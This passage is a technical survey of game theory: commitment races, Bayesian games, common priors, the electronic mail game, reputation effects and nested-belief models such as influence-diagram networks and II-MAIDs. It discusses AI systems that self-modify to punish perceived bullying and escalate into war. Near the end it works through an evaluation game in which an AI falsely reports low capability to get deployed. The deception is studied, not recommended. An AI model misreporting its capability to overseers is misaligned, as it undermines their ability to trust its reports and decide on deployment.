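Adding up payoffs doesn't settle the running game either. Up-Right gives S 4 and F 0, and Down-Right gives them 3 and 1, so both total 4. To maximize the total, F should play Right, but S could play either Up or Down. Doubling F's payoffs doesn't change what F wants, but it makes the totals 4 and 5, so Down-Right now has the highest total. Money gives the players in an experiment a common scale, but utility functions generally don't have one.

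### Chicken and commitment races

In the running game, F loses nothing by letting S lead. Conflict is harder to avoid when both players want to lead, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3.

A first mover expects the other driver to swerve if it goes straight, and to go straight if it swerves, so it goes straight and expects a payoff of 3. If both drivers are first movers, they crash. Mixed policies don't help, because a driver's payoff rises with its probability of going straight as long as the other driver swerves.

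Deciding whether to reason as a first mover is another game of Chicken. A first mover facing a best responder gets 3 and the best responder gets 1, so each driver would like to be the only first mover. Each would also rather be a best responder than meet another first mover.

The battle of the sexes has a milder form of the same problem. The first player goes to the opera and the second to the football, each expecting the other to follow. Both get 0, although they would both have done better by meeting at either place. Colman and Stirk classify both games as not Stackelberg-soluble.

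A driver can also try to win at Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which works if the other driver sees it in time to swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this creates an incentive to commit as early as possible. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it has learned about if resisting would leave it worse off, unless it worries enough about its reputation. Others can therefore gain by committing before it does. The agent has the same incentive, since it can protect itself by committing to resist before they commit.

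Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. If two agents commit without knowing about each other, they may lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, like two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

This happens only if each agent expects the other to learn of its commitment in time to respond, and neither learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Two first movers in Chicken are in much the same position, except that they haven't committed to anything. Each acts as if it had already thrown out its steering wheel and the other had seen it do so.

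Kokotajlo is mainly concerned about advanced AI. In his example, two AI systems each modify themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two rules for dividing the gains from an agreement can recommend different divisions. Years later the systems meet, each treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up in an all-out war. He is particularly worried about systems that become *updateless*, which roughly means that they stick to the policy that looked best before they learned about their situation. He compares this to making many commitments at once.

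Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not avoid such disasters, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to know which commitments are better. Each system benefits from committing sooner, even though all of them would benefit from learning more first.

Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that AI systems may find it much easier to make binding and credible commitments, since they can alter their own code, and that they may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly battles, especially where there is no government to stop them.

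A third objection is that any system foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many similar arguments and be too incompetent to do much damage. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. He says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. He explains how a race could start but doesn't show how likely one is.

A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would remove some of the danger. Each driver could announce that it will go straight, see what the other has announced, and withdraw before the announcement becomes binding. But each would want the other to withdraw first, so the delay helps only if the drivers also have a rule for who gives way.

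## Probabilities over what the other players are like

Two first movers crash in Chicken because each is certain that the other will give way, and a belief model can't represent doubt. A driver that could assign probabilities would risk going straight, for a payoff of 3 instead of 1, only if it thought the other would give way with probability above 1/3. Game theorists have long used a richer description, in which each player has a probability distribution over everything it doesn't know about the others, including what they believe.

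### Types and Bayesian games

Suppose S and F don't know each other's payoffs. S's choice then depends on what S thinks F wants. It also depends on what S thinks F thinks S wants, because that affects what F will do. These beliefs about beliefs continue without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games with incomplete information, which are games where players don't fully know the rules or the payoffs.

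Harsanyi put everything private about a player, both its payoffs and its beliefs about the others, into a single label, the player's type. He then replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery, which draws a type for each player. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the lottery's probabilities. The players are therefore uncertain only about the result of a draw, a kind of uncertainty game theorists already knew how to handle. In his example of two firms competing on price, two draws set the firms' costs and resources, and two more set how much each firm knows about the other's.

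The result is a Bayesian game. As Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, define it, it has players, actions, types, payoffs that depend on everyone's types and actions, and a probability distribution P over combinations of types, called the common prior. A player of type *t* believes that the others have types *t*′ with probability

P(*t*′ | *t*) = P(*t*, *t*′) / P(*t*).

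In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of each player maximises its expected payoff, given these beliefs and the policies of all the other players' types.

For example, suppose S and F each have two types. The ordinary types have the payoffs of the running game. A Down-loving S gets 1 from Down and 0 from Up whatever F does, and a Left-loving F gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right whatever S does. The common prior is as follows.

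| | Ordinary F | Left-loving F |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary S** | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Down-loving S** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

An ordinary F believes that S is ordinary with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, so it expects Down with probability 2/3 and plays Right. An ordinary S plays Up, as it would against any F. It believes that F is ordinary with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8. With known payoffs it would get 2, so it gains from F's suspicion that S likes Down.

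### Closing the regress

The same table determines beliefs of every order. An ordinary S gives probability 0.4 to a type of F that believes S is ordinary with probability 1/3, and 0.6 to a type that believes this with probability 3/4. The table also determines what S believes about F's beliefs about S's beliefs, and so on.

Types generate hierarchies of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985) proved in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* that every reasonable hierarchy also fits into a type. Let Θ be the set of possible parameters of the game, such as its payoff tables. A player's first-order belief is a probability distribution over Θ. Its second-order belief is a distribution over Θ and everyone's first-order beliefs, and each further order adds everyone's beliefs of the order below. Mertens and Zamir require that beliefs of different orders agree where they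 overlap and that players be certain of their own beliefs.

If Θ is compact, as any finite set is, there is then a set T of types for which

T = the set of all probability distributions over Θ × Tⁿ⁻¹,

where *n* is the number of players and the equality holds up to a relabelling that preserves beliefs. A type is thus a probability distribution over the parameters and the other players' types. The definition is circular, but the theorem guarantees that something satisfies it. T is usually enormous even when Θ is small, so Mertens and Zamir also show that finite models can approximate any model of this kind as closely as one likes.

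### Should everyone start from the same prior?

The equation for T does not require the players' beliefs to come from a single lottery. Harsanyi calls a game consistent if some common prior produces everyone's beliefs, and inconsistent otherwise. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, he argues for treating a game as consistent unless there are special reasons not to.

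The usual reason for assuming a common prior is that differences in belief should come from differences in information. If two people have seen the same evidence and still disagree, one of them has presumably seen something the model leaves out, and the modeller should add it. The assumption also rules out some strange behaviour. If S thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.8 and F thinks 0.2, and each knows the other's view, both will happily bet at even odds, and each expects to win 0.6 per unit staked. Players with a common prior wouldn't do this, because each would treat the other's willingness to bet as evidence.

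The economist Stephen Morris has objected that rationality governs how people revise their beliefs, not which beliefs they start with, so two rational people can have different priors just as they can have different tastes. Faruk Gul has objected that in most real situations no lottery drew the players' types, and there was no earlier stage at which they all had the same information. The lottery is then only a device for writing down the players' current beliefs, and such a device doesn't require a shared prior.

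Maschler, Solan and Zamir add in their textbook that consistent beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs, so beliefs picked at random would almost never be consistent. The example with two types each shows why. It involves four beliefs, one for each type. Writing odds for a probability divided by its complement, a common prior that gives every combination positive probability exists only if

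odds(F ordinary | S ordinary) / odds(F ordinary | S Down-loving) = odds(S ordinary | F ordinary) / odds(S ordinary | F Left-loving).

Both sides equal 1/6 with the numbers above. If only one of the four beliefs changes, the equation fails. The beliefs that satisfy it form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, so they take up none of that space's volume.

The remark is weaker than it sounds. If only F has private information, then S has a single type and any belief S has about F is consistent with a common prior. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), point out that finite models with a common prior, if large enough, can approximate any hierarchy of beliefs up to any finite order. So an observer who knows only the first ten orders of beliefs, and those with a little error, can never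 rule out a common prior.

Mertens and Zamir prove that each player can tell from its own beliefs whether all the players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior, and can work out that prior if they are. They also show that Nash equilibrium is well defined without a common prior. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the common prior assumption for influence diagrams with nested beliefs.

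### A belief model as a special case

A Bayesian game differs from a belief model in two ways. It adds probabilities, but its equilibrium also holds the other players' policies fixed. An ordinary S therefore plays Up in every Bayesian equilibrium of the running game, whatever it believes about F. To get a first mover with doubts, one has to keep the expected response from Definition 19 and add only the probabilities. S then chooses the policy *s* that maximises

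Σ_t P(*t*) · E[U | *s*, *a*_t(*s*), *c*₀],

where *t* runs over the possible types of the other players, *a*_t(*s*) is the joint best response of those types that S prefers, and *c*₀ is the setting of everything else. A belief model is the case in which one combination of utility functions has probability 1.

The ordinary S in the example gives probability 0.4 to an F that will adapt. A Left-loving F is the same to S as a device stuck at Left, so the earlier threshold of 1/4 applies, and an S that could commit would play Up half the time.

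S can also represent "not an agent" as a type that always takes the same action. Harsanyi treats an unavailable action as one with an extremely low payoff, so S can model a device stuck at Left as a player who would get an extremely low payoff from Right. S's doubt about whether F is an agent then becomes part of S's probability distribution over F's types.

But this coding erases the difference between a device and an agent with a strong preference. Paying 2 would make an F that prefers Left switch to Right, but it would have no effect on a jammed device. Even the player for whom Right is disastrous would switch for a large enough payment, so the coding wrongly predicts that the device would too. The coding also requires the device to have beliefs about S, because every type has them. These beliefs don't affect what the device does, yet a common prior constrains them.

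Under Definition 19, S reads the device's setting from the context, so the same belief model works whether the device is stuck at Left or at Right. A Bayesian game loses this too, because it treats the two settings as different types and S needs a probability for each.

In exchange, the Bayesian approach can record doubts about parts of the world that aren't agents. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, study players who don't know which causal graph connects their actions to the results. A single decision maker in this position gives each graph *g* a probability P(*g*) and chooses the action *a* that maximises

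Σ_c *u*(*c*) Σ_g P_g(*c* | do(*a*)) P(*g*),

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consequence *c*, and "do" means that the agent sets the action rather than merely observing it. For example, suppose a firm gives probability 0.6 to a graph in which advertising raises the chance of a good year from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.4 to a graph in which it does nothing. Advertising then raises the chance of a good year to 0.54 on average, and is worth buying if it costs less than 24% of what a good year is worth. In a causal Nash equilibrium, each player makes this calculation with the other players' actions held fixed, so nobody in it is a first mover.

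### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that S can go badly wrong by considering only the first few orders of belief.

In *Rubinstein's Proof*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through a version with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. In the first of two possible states (probability 0.51), both players get 2 if both choose A. In the second (probability 0.49), both get 2 if both choose B, and a player who chooses A gets 0. In either state, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A gets −4.

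Only Lizzi sees the state. If it is the second, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent. The number is usually large, so both know that the state is the second, both know that they both know, and so on for dozens of steps. It seems obvious that they should choose B.

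In fact they never do so in equilibrium:

1. In the first state Lizzi chooses A.
2. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the state is the first or Lizzi's message got lost. The probability of the first state is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.0049), or about 0.99. A is then worth at least 1.98 to Joanna and B at most −3.94, so she chooses A.
3. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost or Joanna's confirmation did. The first has probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), or about 0.503, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, Joanna chooses A. B is therefore worth at most −4 × 0.503 + 2 × 0.497, which is about −1.02, and A is worth 0. Lizzi chooses A.
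4. If Joanna's computer has sent one message, she is in the same position with respect to Lizzi, and so on for every number.

Making the network more reliable doesn't help. As the chance of loss falls, the probability in the third step approaches one half from above, and the value of B never rises above −1.

The confirmations prevent coordination. If Lizzi's computer sent one message and nobody confirmed it, Lizzi would be 99% sure that Joanna had received it, B would be worth 1.94 to her, and the two could coordinate on B whenever the message arrived. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically, provided messages fail rarely enough. But *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing of messages and with more than two players.

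### Any reasonable action can become the only one

Weinstein and Yildiz show that the electronic mail game is an instance of a more general result. In their version, two players choose whether to attack. Each gets θ if both attack, a lone attacker gets θ − 1, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. If everyone knows that θ = 2/5, both attacking and neither attacking are equilibria.

Suppose θ is either 2/5 or −2/5, and attacking is never worthwhile at −2/5. One player learns θ. If it is 2/5, the players exchange messages as before, and each message has a 50% chance of getting lost. The argument about Lizzi and Joanna applies, so nobody ever attacks. But if the other possible value is 6/5, where attacking is always worthwhile, the same argument applies in reverse and everybody attacks. In both cases, a player who has counted 100 messages knows that θ = 2/5, that the other player knows this,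 and so on through 100 orders, but it attacks only if the other possible value was 6/5.

The theorem concerns *rationalizable* actions, which are those left after repeatedly deleting every action that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining actions. For any player in a finite model and any of its rationalizable actions, there are players with almost the same beliefs, up to any chosen order, for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. So if a theory picks out one of several rationalizable actions, knowing finitely many orders of belief can never confirm that the theory applies.

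The result assumes richness, meaning that each action would be strictly best under some possible payoffs, whatever the others did. Penta (2013) objects that this amounts to dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which is often more than a reasonable test of robustness requires. The result also depends on how one measures closeness. Both models of the attack give θ = 2/5 a prior probability of only one half. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the prior probability has to be close to 1, as in work by Kajii and Morris, one can still construct a model in which staying put is the only outcome, but not one in which attacking is.

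This result doesn't affect the running game when neither player can commit. Up is the only rationalizable action for S, and Left is then the only one for F, so small changes in high-order beliefs don't change what either player does. The result also doesn't matter when S moves first and F sees S's policy before choosing. F's response then doesn't depend on what F believes about S's goals, so S needs only a first-order belief about F's goals. If F doesn't see the policy, F has to guess it, and all the higher-order beliefs matter again.

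### Small doubts and reputation

Small doubts can also help the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. If two players repeat the game a known number of times, both defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. People in experiments often cooperate for a while anyway.

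Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, explain cooperation by one player's small doubt about what the other is like. Column believes with probability *q* that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating at first and then copying Column's last move. Row is in fact an ordinary player.

If Row departs from tit-for-tat, both players know that it is ordinary, and both defect from then on. An ordinary Row therefore gains at most 1.5 by defecting. If Row keeps up the pretence, Column has a reason to cooperate, because cooperating until Row defects earns Column at least *qn* − 1 over the *n* remaining rounds. A Row that plays tit-for-tat never ends up more than 2.5 behind Column. When *n* is large, keeping up the pretence is therefore worth more than 1.5 to Row, so Row cooperates whenever Column has just done so.

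With *q* = 1%, the proof guarantees this as long as more than 702 rounds remain. If no other equilibrium is better for both players, nobody defects until about that point, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. Kreps and colleagues note that the bound is loose. When Column is almost certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

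The doubt can even be only about what another player believes. Suppose Row is ordinary and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column acts fooled because doing so earns a higher payoff. But if Column instead thinks Row might enjoy mutual cooperation, which would change Row's payoffs within each round, and Row has no doubts about Column, both still defect throughout. If each has such doubts about the other, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. No utility function that adds up a payoff for each round is equivalent to tit-for-tat, so it matters here whether S describes another player by its policy or by its goals.

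Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory, where it seemed to predict behaviour well. But theories of this kind can account for many different outcomes. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* shows that a slight departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games*, prove that small changes in beliefs can make any such outcome of a repeated game the only rationalizable one.

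By the same reasoning, S can earn nearly the first mover's payoff without being able to commit. Suppose S plays the running game repeatedly against a new F each time, and each F has seen S's earlier moves. Every F initially assigns a small probability ρ to S being a device that always plays Down.

In the last round an ordinary S plays Up, so F answers Right only if it thinks the device is more likely than not. With two rounds left, S can give up 1 by playing Down and gain 2 in the last round if F then answers Right. In equilibrium an ordinary S does this just often enough to leave F undecided after seeing Down, which makes the overall probability of Down 2ρ. F therefore answers Right with two rounds left if ρ exceeds 1/4. Each additional round halves this threshold, to 1/8, 1/16 and so on. With ρ = 1% and 100 rounds, S plays Down for the first 93, every F answers Right for the first 94, and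 S expects 295 in total. Always playing Up against players without doubts would give it 200, and committing to Down would give it 300.

### When approximate common knowledge is enough

In the same year as Rubinstein's article, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a way to tell harmless doubts from harmful ones. They call an event *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This is weaker than common knowledge, which requires certainty at each step. They show that, for a fixed game, if the payoffs are common *p*-belief with *p* close enough to 1, each equilibrium of the game with known payoffs has an approximate equilibrium close to it.

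Lizzi and Joanna fail this test. Choosing B is best only if the other player chooses it with probability at least 2/3. But a player whose last message went unanswered always thinks it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was. So however many messages arrive, the second state is never common *p*-belief for any *p* above about 0.497. If the players instead use a single message with no confirmation, the second state becomes common 0.99-belief whenever that message arrives. Players who agree on a hundred orders of belief can therefore be further from common knowledge, in the sense that matters for their choice, than players who have exchanged one message.

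Weinstein and Yildiz regard measures of closeness like Monderer and Samet's as complementary to their own approach. Under such measures, two players are close only if they would behave alike. Weinstein and Yildiz instead ask what an observer can predict from finitely many orders of belief.

How close *p* has to be to 1 depends on the game. In the repeated running game, when ρ is 1%, it is common 0.99-belief at the start that S is ordinary. With two rounds, an ordinary S plays Down only about 1% of the time in the first round, and F still answers Left. With 100 rounds, the same doubt changes almost everything both players do.

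## Models of other agents that contain further models

In a Bayesian game, it can be unclear whether two types of F differ in what they want or in what they believe. Computer scientists have developed formalisms that represent wants and beliefs separately. These give S an explicit model of F, which may contain F's model of S, and so on. A belief model has only the first level, S's model of F. Most formalisms with more levels, however, leave out the expectation that F's policy will change with S's.

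### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, represent each way of seeing a situation as a separate multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), called a block. In each block, every decision has a "Mod" node for each agent. Its values are blocks, and its probabilities are that agent's beliefs about which block the decision maker is using.

Suppose S thinks that F is an ordinary player with probability 0.6 and a device stuck at Left with probability 0.4. The network then needs two blocks. The top-level block is the running game, and the other is a copy in which F's decision node is replaced with a chance node that always returns Left. S's Mod node for F's decision gives the two blocks probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. This represents S's doubt about whether F is an agent without assigning preferences to the device. Blocks can also refer to each other in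 a loop, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think".

To solve a network, one converts it into a single MAID:

1. For each decision in each block, create a node for the owner's best response in that block.
2. For each agent, add a node for what that agent expects the decision to be. This node copies the policy from whichever block the agent's Mod node selects.
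3. Connect the blocks through these nodes and find a Nash equilibrium of the whole.

S therefore holds F's policy fixed, as in a Bayesian game, and plays Up whatever probabilities its Mod node contains.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that any Bayesian game can be converted into a network of proportional size, while converting a network into a Bayesian game can make it exponentially larger. With ten players of two types each, a Bayesian game written out in full needs, for every type, a probability for each of the 512 combinations of the other players' types. If those types are independent, nine numbers are enough, and a network can use this shorter form. Gal and Pfeffer also object that a type mixes two kinds of information. A poker player's type includes both her cards and her opinion of how often her opponent bluffs, whereas a network represents the cards with observed nodes and the opinion with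 the choice of blocks.

An agent's models of several others can also depend on one another. For example, Alice is standing for re-election as chair of a committee. She thinks Bob and Carol may have agreed to vote together, either for Bob (probability 0.3) or for Carol (0.5). A single node for the agreement influences both of Alice's Mod nodes, so in her model, if Bob votes for Carol, Carol probably does too. Alice votes for Carol because Alice gets some credit for backing the winner. A belief model could only list Bob and Carol as two agents who best-respond to each other.

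### What an agent should do and what it does

An agent also has a Mod node for its own decision. If this node gives probability *m* to another block, the agent's actual policy is

(1 − *m*) × its best response in this block + *m* × its policy in the other block.

Gal and Pfeffer call the first component the best response strategy and the whole mixture the actually played strategy. Other agents respond to the actually played strategy, and so does the agent itself when it plans ahead.

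Gal and Pfeffer give the example of a toothpaste company that decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. Advertising raises the probability of high sales from 0.5 to 0.7, but the managers know that once they have advertised they will believe it is 0.9. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that the company should not advertise, because it would then produce too much, but their payoffs don't support this. At the true probability of 0.7, a company that has advertised earns 28 on average if it increases production and 23 if it doesn't, so overconfidence does no harm.

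The example works if the worst outcome after advertising, high production with low sales, costs the company 200 instead of 70. Overconfident managers then expect to earn 43 by increasing production and 41 by leaving it unchanged, so they increase it, but the company earns −11 on average. A company that foresees this does better by not advertising, which earns 15. Without the bias, it would advertise, leave production unchanged and earn 23.

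A network can represent a first mover in the same way, although Gal and Pfeffer don't discuss this case. The modeler adds a block in which F sees S's action before choosing, and points S's Mod node to it. S then plays Down, as it would if F were watching. F's best response to S's actual policy is Right, so the outcome is Down-Right. The extra block must be solved by backward induction, which requires F to choose a best response to each of S's actions. Nash equilibrium alone would also allow F to play Left after either action, and S would then play Up.

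In this description, S's best response is still Up, so playing Down departs from it. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat first mover rationality as a separate kind of rationality.

### Beliefs that conflict

In Gal and Pfeffer's main example, Alice and Bob manage opposing baseball teams. Alice can tell a runner to steal, which means running for the next base during the pitch. Bob can order a pitchout, a throw that makes a stealing runner easier to catch but leaves Bob worse off if nobody runs. Bob believes that the runner is slow, but he thinks Alice believes the runner is fast with probability 0.8 and slow with probability 0.2. Alice actually knows that the runner is slow.

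When Alice's team is ahead, her expected utility is the average of the published payoffs, weighted by how likely the runner is to be caught. Bob's is the negative of hers.

| | Pitchout | No pitchout |
|---|---|---|
| **Steal, fast runner** | 42 | 72 |
| **Steal, slow runner** | −26 | −4 |
| **No steal** | 10 | 0 |

Alice should steal if the runner is fast and not if he is slow, whatever Bob does. Bob therefore expects her to steal with probability 0.8. Ordering a pitchout is worth 0.8 × 26 − 0.2 × 10 = 18.8 to him, and not ordering one is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so he orders one. Alice doesn't steal, so Bob loses 10.

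Gal and Pfeffer report the opposite choice for Bob, reasoning that a slow runner will probably be caught anyway. With their payoffs, a pitchout raises Bob's payoff by 22 if Alice steals and lowers it by 10 if she doesn't, so he should order one whenever he thinks the probability of a steal is above 0.31.

Bob knows that Alice is an agent, knows exactly what she wants, and is right about the runner. But he misjudges what Alice believes about the runner, which a belief model can't represent.

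Gal and Pfeffer do not assume a common prior for their belief hierarchies, although Foxabbott and colleagues write that they do. Gal and Pfeffer introduce the example specifically to relax that assumption, and its numbers violate it. Bob gives probability 0.8 to the runner being slow, while Alice is certain that the runner is fast. If both players' beliefs came from one prior, that prior would have to give this combination some probability, and Alice could then not be certain. Foxabbott and colleagues may be thinking of the equivalence between networks and Bayesian games, which usually come with a common prior, but the Bayesian games that Gal and Pfeffer use allow each player its own probabilities for the others' types.

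### An experiment with rock-paper-scissors

Gal and Pfeffer tested a network against programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. The equilibrium strategy, playing each move a third of the time, breaks even against everyone, so a program can win only by predicting its opponent. The competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, also allowed for the possibility that its opponents were predicting its moves.

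In the network, Bob has an algorithm that predicts Alice's next move from the previous four rounds. He also has three models of how she might use such a prediction herself.

| Alice's reasoning | Her move if the prediction is rock |
|---|---|
| She follows the prediction | Rock |
| She expects Bob to play paper to beat rock | Scissors |
| She expects Bob to foresee scissors and play rock | Paper |

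After every round, Bob's program re-estimates how likely each model is and then plays its best response.

The program played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the competition's ten best entries, scoring 1 for each round won and −1 for each round lost. It won every match. It did best against programs that predicted a single next move without considering that their opponent might be modelling them. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* gives the margins only in a chart whose scale ends at 400 points. If these are averages per match, as seems likely, the program beat no opponent by an average of more than 400 points over 3,000 rounds.

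Gal and Pfeffer used different conditions from the competition. They stopped Iocaine Powder from switching to equilibrium play when it was losing, because that would have hidden the reasoning they wanted their program to learn. They also limited the other programs to the last 100 rounds of history, which was still more than the network used.

The network's wins don't establish Gal and Pfeffer's conclusion that it could infer how deeply its opponents were reasoning. Starting from rock, three successive best responses lead back to rock, so an Alice who reasons four steps ahead plays paper, just like one who simply expects Bob to play rock. A program could learn how often Alice plays the predicted move, the move that beats it and the move that loses to it, without modeling her reasoning. When the prediction is a single move, that program would play the same way as the network. A comparison with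 such a program would have shown whether the nested models contributed anything.

### Incomplete-information MAIDs

Foxabbott and colleagues call their formalism an incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID. It consists of a set of agents, a set of *subjective MAIDs*, and one member of that set that describes the real situation. Each subjective MAID *m* is a MAID together with a probability distribution for each agent *i* over the whole set of subjective MAIDs. Write P_i(*m*′ | *m*) for the probability that agent *i* gives to *m*′ when *m* is the real situation. A *coherence condition* requires agents to be certain of their own beliefs:

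P_i({*m*′ : P_i(· | *m*′) = P_i(· | *m*)} | *m*) = 1 for every *i* and *m*.

Their example is an evaluation game. An AI system has high capability with probability 0.1 and low capability with probability 0.9. It sees its own capability and reports it as high or low. A human sees both the report and the true capability, then decides whether to deploy the AI. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 0 for not deploying it, 1 for deploying it after an honest report and −5 after a dishonest one.

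The AI wrongly believes that the human sees only the report and cares about capability instead of honesty. It thinks the human assigns a utility of 1 to deploying a low-capability system and −5 to deploying a high-capability one.

Two subjective MAIDs are enough to describe this. The real one is *h*, but the AI believes it is *a*. In *h*, the human is certain of *h* and the AI is certain of *a*. In *a*, both are certain of *a*. The AI therefore believes that *a* is true and that this is common knowledge, and the human knows that the AI believes this. No common prior fits these beliefs, because the AI gives *h* probability 0 in both MAIDs.

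Game theorists often describe a game as a tree, or *extensive-form game*, in which each branch is a possible sequence of moves. Existing procedures convert a MAID into an equivalent tree and a tree into an equivalent MAID. Foxabbott and colleagues apply these to every subjective MAID and carry the beliefs over unchanged. They also group an agent's decision points, even across different games, if the agent has the same observations and available actions at each, since it must follow the same policy at all of them. They prove that each agent's expected utility, judged by its own beliefs, is the same in both descriptions. It follows that an II-MAID has a Nash equilibrium if everything in it is finite and agents remember what they have seen and done.

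### The objection to Nash equilibrium

Foxabbott and colleagues argue that Nash equilibrium is the wrong solution for such games. It requires each agent to best-respond according to its own beliefs, but doesn't require the agent to believe that the others do the same.

Suppose the AI always reports low, and the human deploys it exactly when its report is honest. The human's policy must also specify what to do in *a*. Since the human is certain that *a* is false, any behaviour there is a best response. The AI, however, believes that *a* is true and that the human knows it. In *a*, a human facing an AI that always reports low would do best to deploy it every time, which is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. The AI in this equilibrium therefore expects the human to act irrationally, without any explanation for why it should expect this.

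This shows that the equilibrium condition is too weak, but one could strengthen it by requiring a best response in every subjective MAID, whether real or imagined. The Bayesian equilibrium that Foxabbott and colleagues define for trees has this property, and they prove that finite games have one even without a common prior. They don't extend it to II-MAIDs because it belongs to a stage before the agents know their own beliefs, and II-MAIDs don't represent that stage. Gal and Pfeffer also require a best response in every block of their networks.

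### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit how deeply beliefs can be nested. A *depth-0* model for an agent fixes the policies of all the others, who have no beliefs and are simply part of the environment. A belief model with an empty list treats other players in the same way. A *depth-k* model gives some probability to a model of depth *k* − 1, and none to anything deeper. The solution works upwards from the bottom:

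1. Take every model of depth 1. The agents in it have beliefs only about depth-0 models, so each faces an ordinary decision problem.
2. Start with decisions after which the agent has no further choices. For each possible observation, choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the depth-0 models in which the observation can occur. Then do the same for earlier decisions.
3. Write these policies into the depth-1 model and delete the agents' beliefs. The whole structure is now one level shallower.
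4. Repeat until every agent in the real game has a policy.

In the evaluation game, suppose the AI believes that the human expects truthful reports. A human who wanted low capability and saw only the report would then deploy the AI exactly when it reported low capability. The AI's best response to such a human is always to report low. The real human foresees this but can see the true capability, and deploys the AI exactly when the report is honest.

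| True capability | Probability | Report | Decision | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | Low | Deploy | 1 | 1 |
| High | 0.1 | Low | Don't deploy | −1 | 0 |

Foxabbott and colleagues don't calculate the totals, which follow from these numbers. The AI expects 1 but gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the human gets 0.9. If the AI always told the truth, the human would always deploy it and both would get 1.

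This result requires both of the AI's mistakes, because with only one of them it would have no reason to lie. If the AI knew that the human could see its capability, but still thought the human wanted low capability, it would expect its report to make no difference. If it knew that the human wanted honesty, but thought the human could see only the report and would trust it, it would expect to be deployed whatever it said.

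The solution also depends on the assumption at the lowest level. If the AI believed that the human expected it always to report the *opposite* of the truth, it would expect to be deployed only if it reported high, so it would always report high. The real human would then deploy it only when its capability was high, and the AI would get −0.8. The choices of Level-1 and Level-2 players likewise depend on what they assume about the players below them.

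The second step of the procedure weighs an agent's models by the probabilities the agent gave them before its observation, which is wrong if the agent is unsure which model is right. This example doesn't reveal the flaw because both agents are certain. Suppose an agent thought two models equally likely and then saw something that happens 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. It should now favour the first by nine to one, but the published formula still weighs them equally. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability of the observation in that model would correct this.

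In the running game, S plays Up at every depth, because Up is dominant. More layers of belief can change what S expects F to do, but they don't lead S to commit to Down.

### Interactive POMDPs

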